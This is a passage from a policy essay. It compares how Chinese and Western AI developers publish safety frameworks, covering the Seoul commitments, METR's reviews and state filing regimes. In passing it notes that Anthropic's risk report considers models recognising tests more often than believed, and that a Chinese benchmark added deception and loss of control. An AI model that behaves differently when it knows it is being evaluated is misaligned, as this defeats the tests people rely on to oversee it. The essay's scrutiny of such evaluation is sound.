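Even so, outsiders can learn much more about the leading American models. The redacted public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the risk that the company's models are misaligned. It includes ways the company's reasoning could be wrong, for instance if its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Critics can challenge that reasoning, as METR did. The most comparable document from a Chinese developer is Tencent's system card for Hy4, which is a rare exception. SemiAnalysis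 found that few Chinese releases come with any safety result.

### Does state involvement explain the difference?

Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight had no framework on METR's list by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three being among the eight would be about 5%. This suggests that the pattern is not just chance, but the evidence is weak because it rests on three companies, two of which joined days before the deadline.

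State influence could explain why Chinese companies promise and publish little about AI safety, because they answer to a regulator that asks for content tests and a ministry whose research institute wrote their pledge without a stop condition. But if closeness to the state alone were the cause, the organisations closest to it should promise and publish the least. CAICT fits that prediction, but Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't, because it has published a framework and named test results.

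Abu Dhabi offers a similar comparison. G42, a technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is on METR's list of companies with frontier safety policies. The government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed the same pledge but had published no such policy. Close government ties evidently don't prevent a developer from publishing one.

A simpler explanation is that Chinese models trail the frontier. A company with a less capable model has fewer dangers to report. The five other signatories without a framework on METR's list weren't leading the field either. Z.ai also acted when its model's hacking ability jumped, which fits this explanation.

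Being behind the frontier may explain why Chinese companies started later on safety frameworks, but it is a poor reason for Z.ai to have had none in July 2026, a month before it delayed a model because of its abilities. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, when the best models could do far less damage than GLM-5.3 can now, and G42 had a framework without ever being at the frontier.

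Open weights could be another reason, since some promises that suit a closed service would be meaningless for a model that anyone can download. But the developer of an open model can still set a threshold, test the model and publish the results. Meta released open models and also published a framework. OpenAI asked METR to review its methods for testing gpt-oss, an open model, and METR published its recommendations with OpenAI's response. Open weights explain why Chinese safeguards often fail after release, but they don't explain why buyers get so little information before release.

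Small safety teams limit how much safety work Chinese companies can do. DeepSeek, for instance, hired Concordia AI to do its assessment. But useful work doesn't always take many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person, which ByteDance and Alibaba could easily afford.

Staff numbers don't appear to determine how much Chinese companies disclose, since start-ups have volunteered more than the largest groups in several cases. All three Chinese signatories in Seoul were start-ups, Z.ai answered detailed questions about its safety work, and DeepSeek paid for an assessment that it couldn't veto. Tencent's system card is an important exception.

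Pressure from courts, the press and investors explains disclosure better than any of these. Anthropic used a filing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, to announce that it had met its research threshold. METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face break-in. A Western company that breaks a safety promise can expect questions from journalists and politicians, and perhaps from its own former employees. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

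Investors alone aren't enough to enforce safety commitments, because shareholders can only hold a company to a threshold it has published. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been listed for years, and listing didn't make them publish safety frameworks. Investors also rewarded Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.2, regardless of whether it had a framework.

This explanation also partly involves the state. If Beijing tells DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, weak press scrutiny of DeepSeek is partly the state's doing. A newspaper that answers to the Propaganda Department is unlikely to investigate whether the CAC tests for the right risks. The state may therefore affect disclosure more by limiting the people who might question developers than by giving developers direct orders.

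The missing frameworks probably have several causes: Chinese companies were behind, and neither their customers nor their regulator asked for a framework. State involvement explains what companies test for much better than it explains the lack of frameworks. Companies check for political content because the CAC requires it.

The European law supports the same conclusion. Regulators in Brussels ask about frontier risks, and a Chinese company has now published an assessment that covers them. If the CAC asked the same questions, Chinese developers would very likely answer, though perhaps only to the CAC.

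### The case for close ties

The best argument for state involvement is that Chinese officials can act before the public uses a product. California's attorney general has to wait until a company breaks the law, and by then a dangerous model may have millions of users. A country without a filing system would have to build one before licensing frontier models, and American politicians are wary of even a voluntary review because it might turn into licensing.

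This power doesn't yet reduce frontier risk, because the filing tests don't cover it. Supporters of the Chinese approach could rightly reply that adding a test is easier than creating a procedure, but the agencies with authority would still need specialists they lack.

China's approach also has the advantage of speed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 19 months later. China's labelling rules and its pledge on agents were both completed faster. When a ministry's institute invites companies to sign something, most of them do. Axios reports that American developers have coordinated on "pacing" by signing a joint letter, which no official can enforce.

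Fast coordination helps only if officials have decided what they want. China moved quickly on labels and agents because the problems were visible and the remedies fairly clear. Neither is true yet of the risks from weapons and loss of control. A government that wants rapid AI development, as Beijing openly does, can also use its influence to make companies move faster.

### The case against them

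Critics of these ties worry most about political priorities. When a start-up's few safety staff prepare a chatbot for the CAC's content tests, they have less time to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A company that passes the content tests may also come to believe, or let its customers believe, that its model is safe in a much broader sense.

On the other hand, companies have developed habits through filing that they would need for frontier testing. They keep question banks, assign responsibility to named people and retest after changes. Some state institutions are also looking at a wider range of risks. CAICT, for example, added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. Filing is a burden, but a serious frontier test would cost a small share of what a large developer spends on a new model.

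Secrecy is a stronger objection, because if only officials see a company's test results, nobody else can tell whether the company tested badly or the officials ignored a warning. Defenders can point out that Western governments keep secrets too. The American benchmark is classified, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Nobody should publish working instructions for an attack, either. The White House and Beijing have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomes.

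Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but Western companies still publish a good deal. METR was able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted the evidence, describe what kind of evidence it was and dispute the company's public conclusion. The CAC doesn't even publish the number of filings it rejects. It could release that number and the general reasons for rejection without helping attackers.

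The lack of independent critics is harder to fix. Fangcun AI and Concordia AI have published unflattering results about DeepSeek's models, so criticism of a product is possible. Evaluators in the West are not fully independent either. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

METR told readers in May that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate, and later criticised the redactions. A Chinese evaluator would need access to a company's records, and the freedom to publish an unfavourable answer, to check whether the company's internal tests support its claims. No Chinese developer is known to have offered both.
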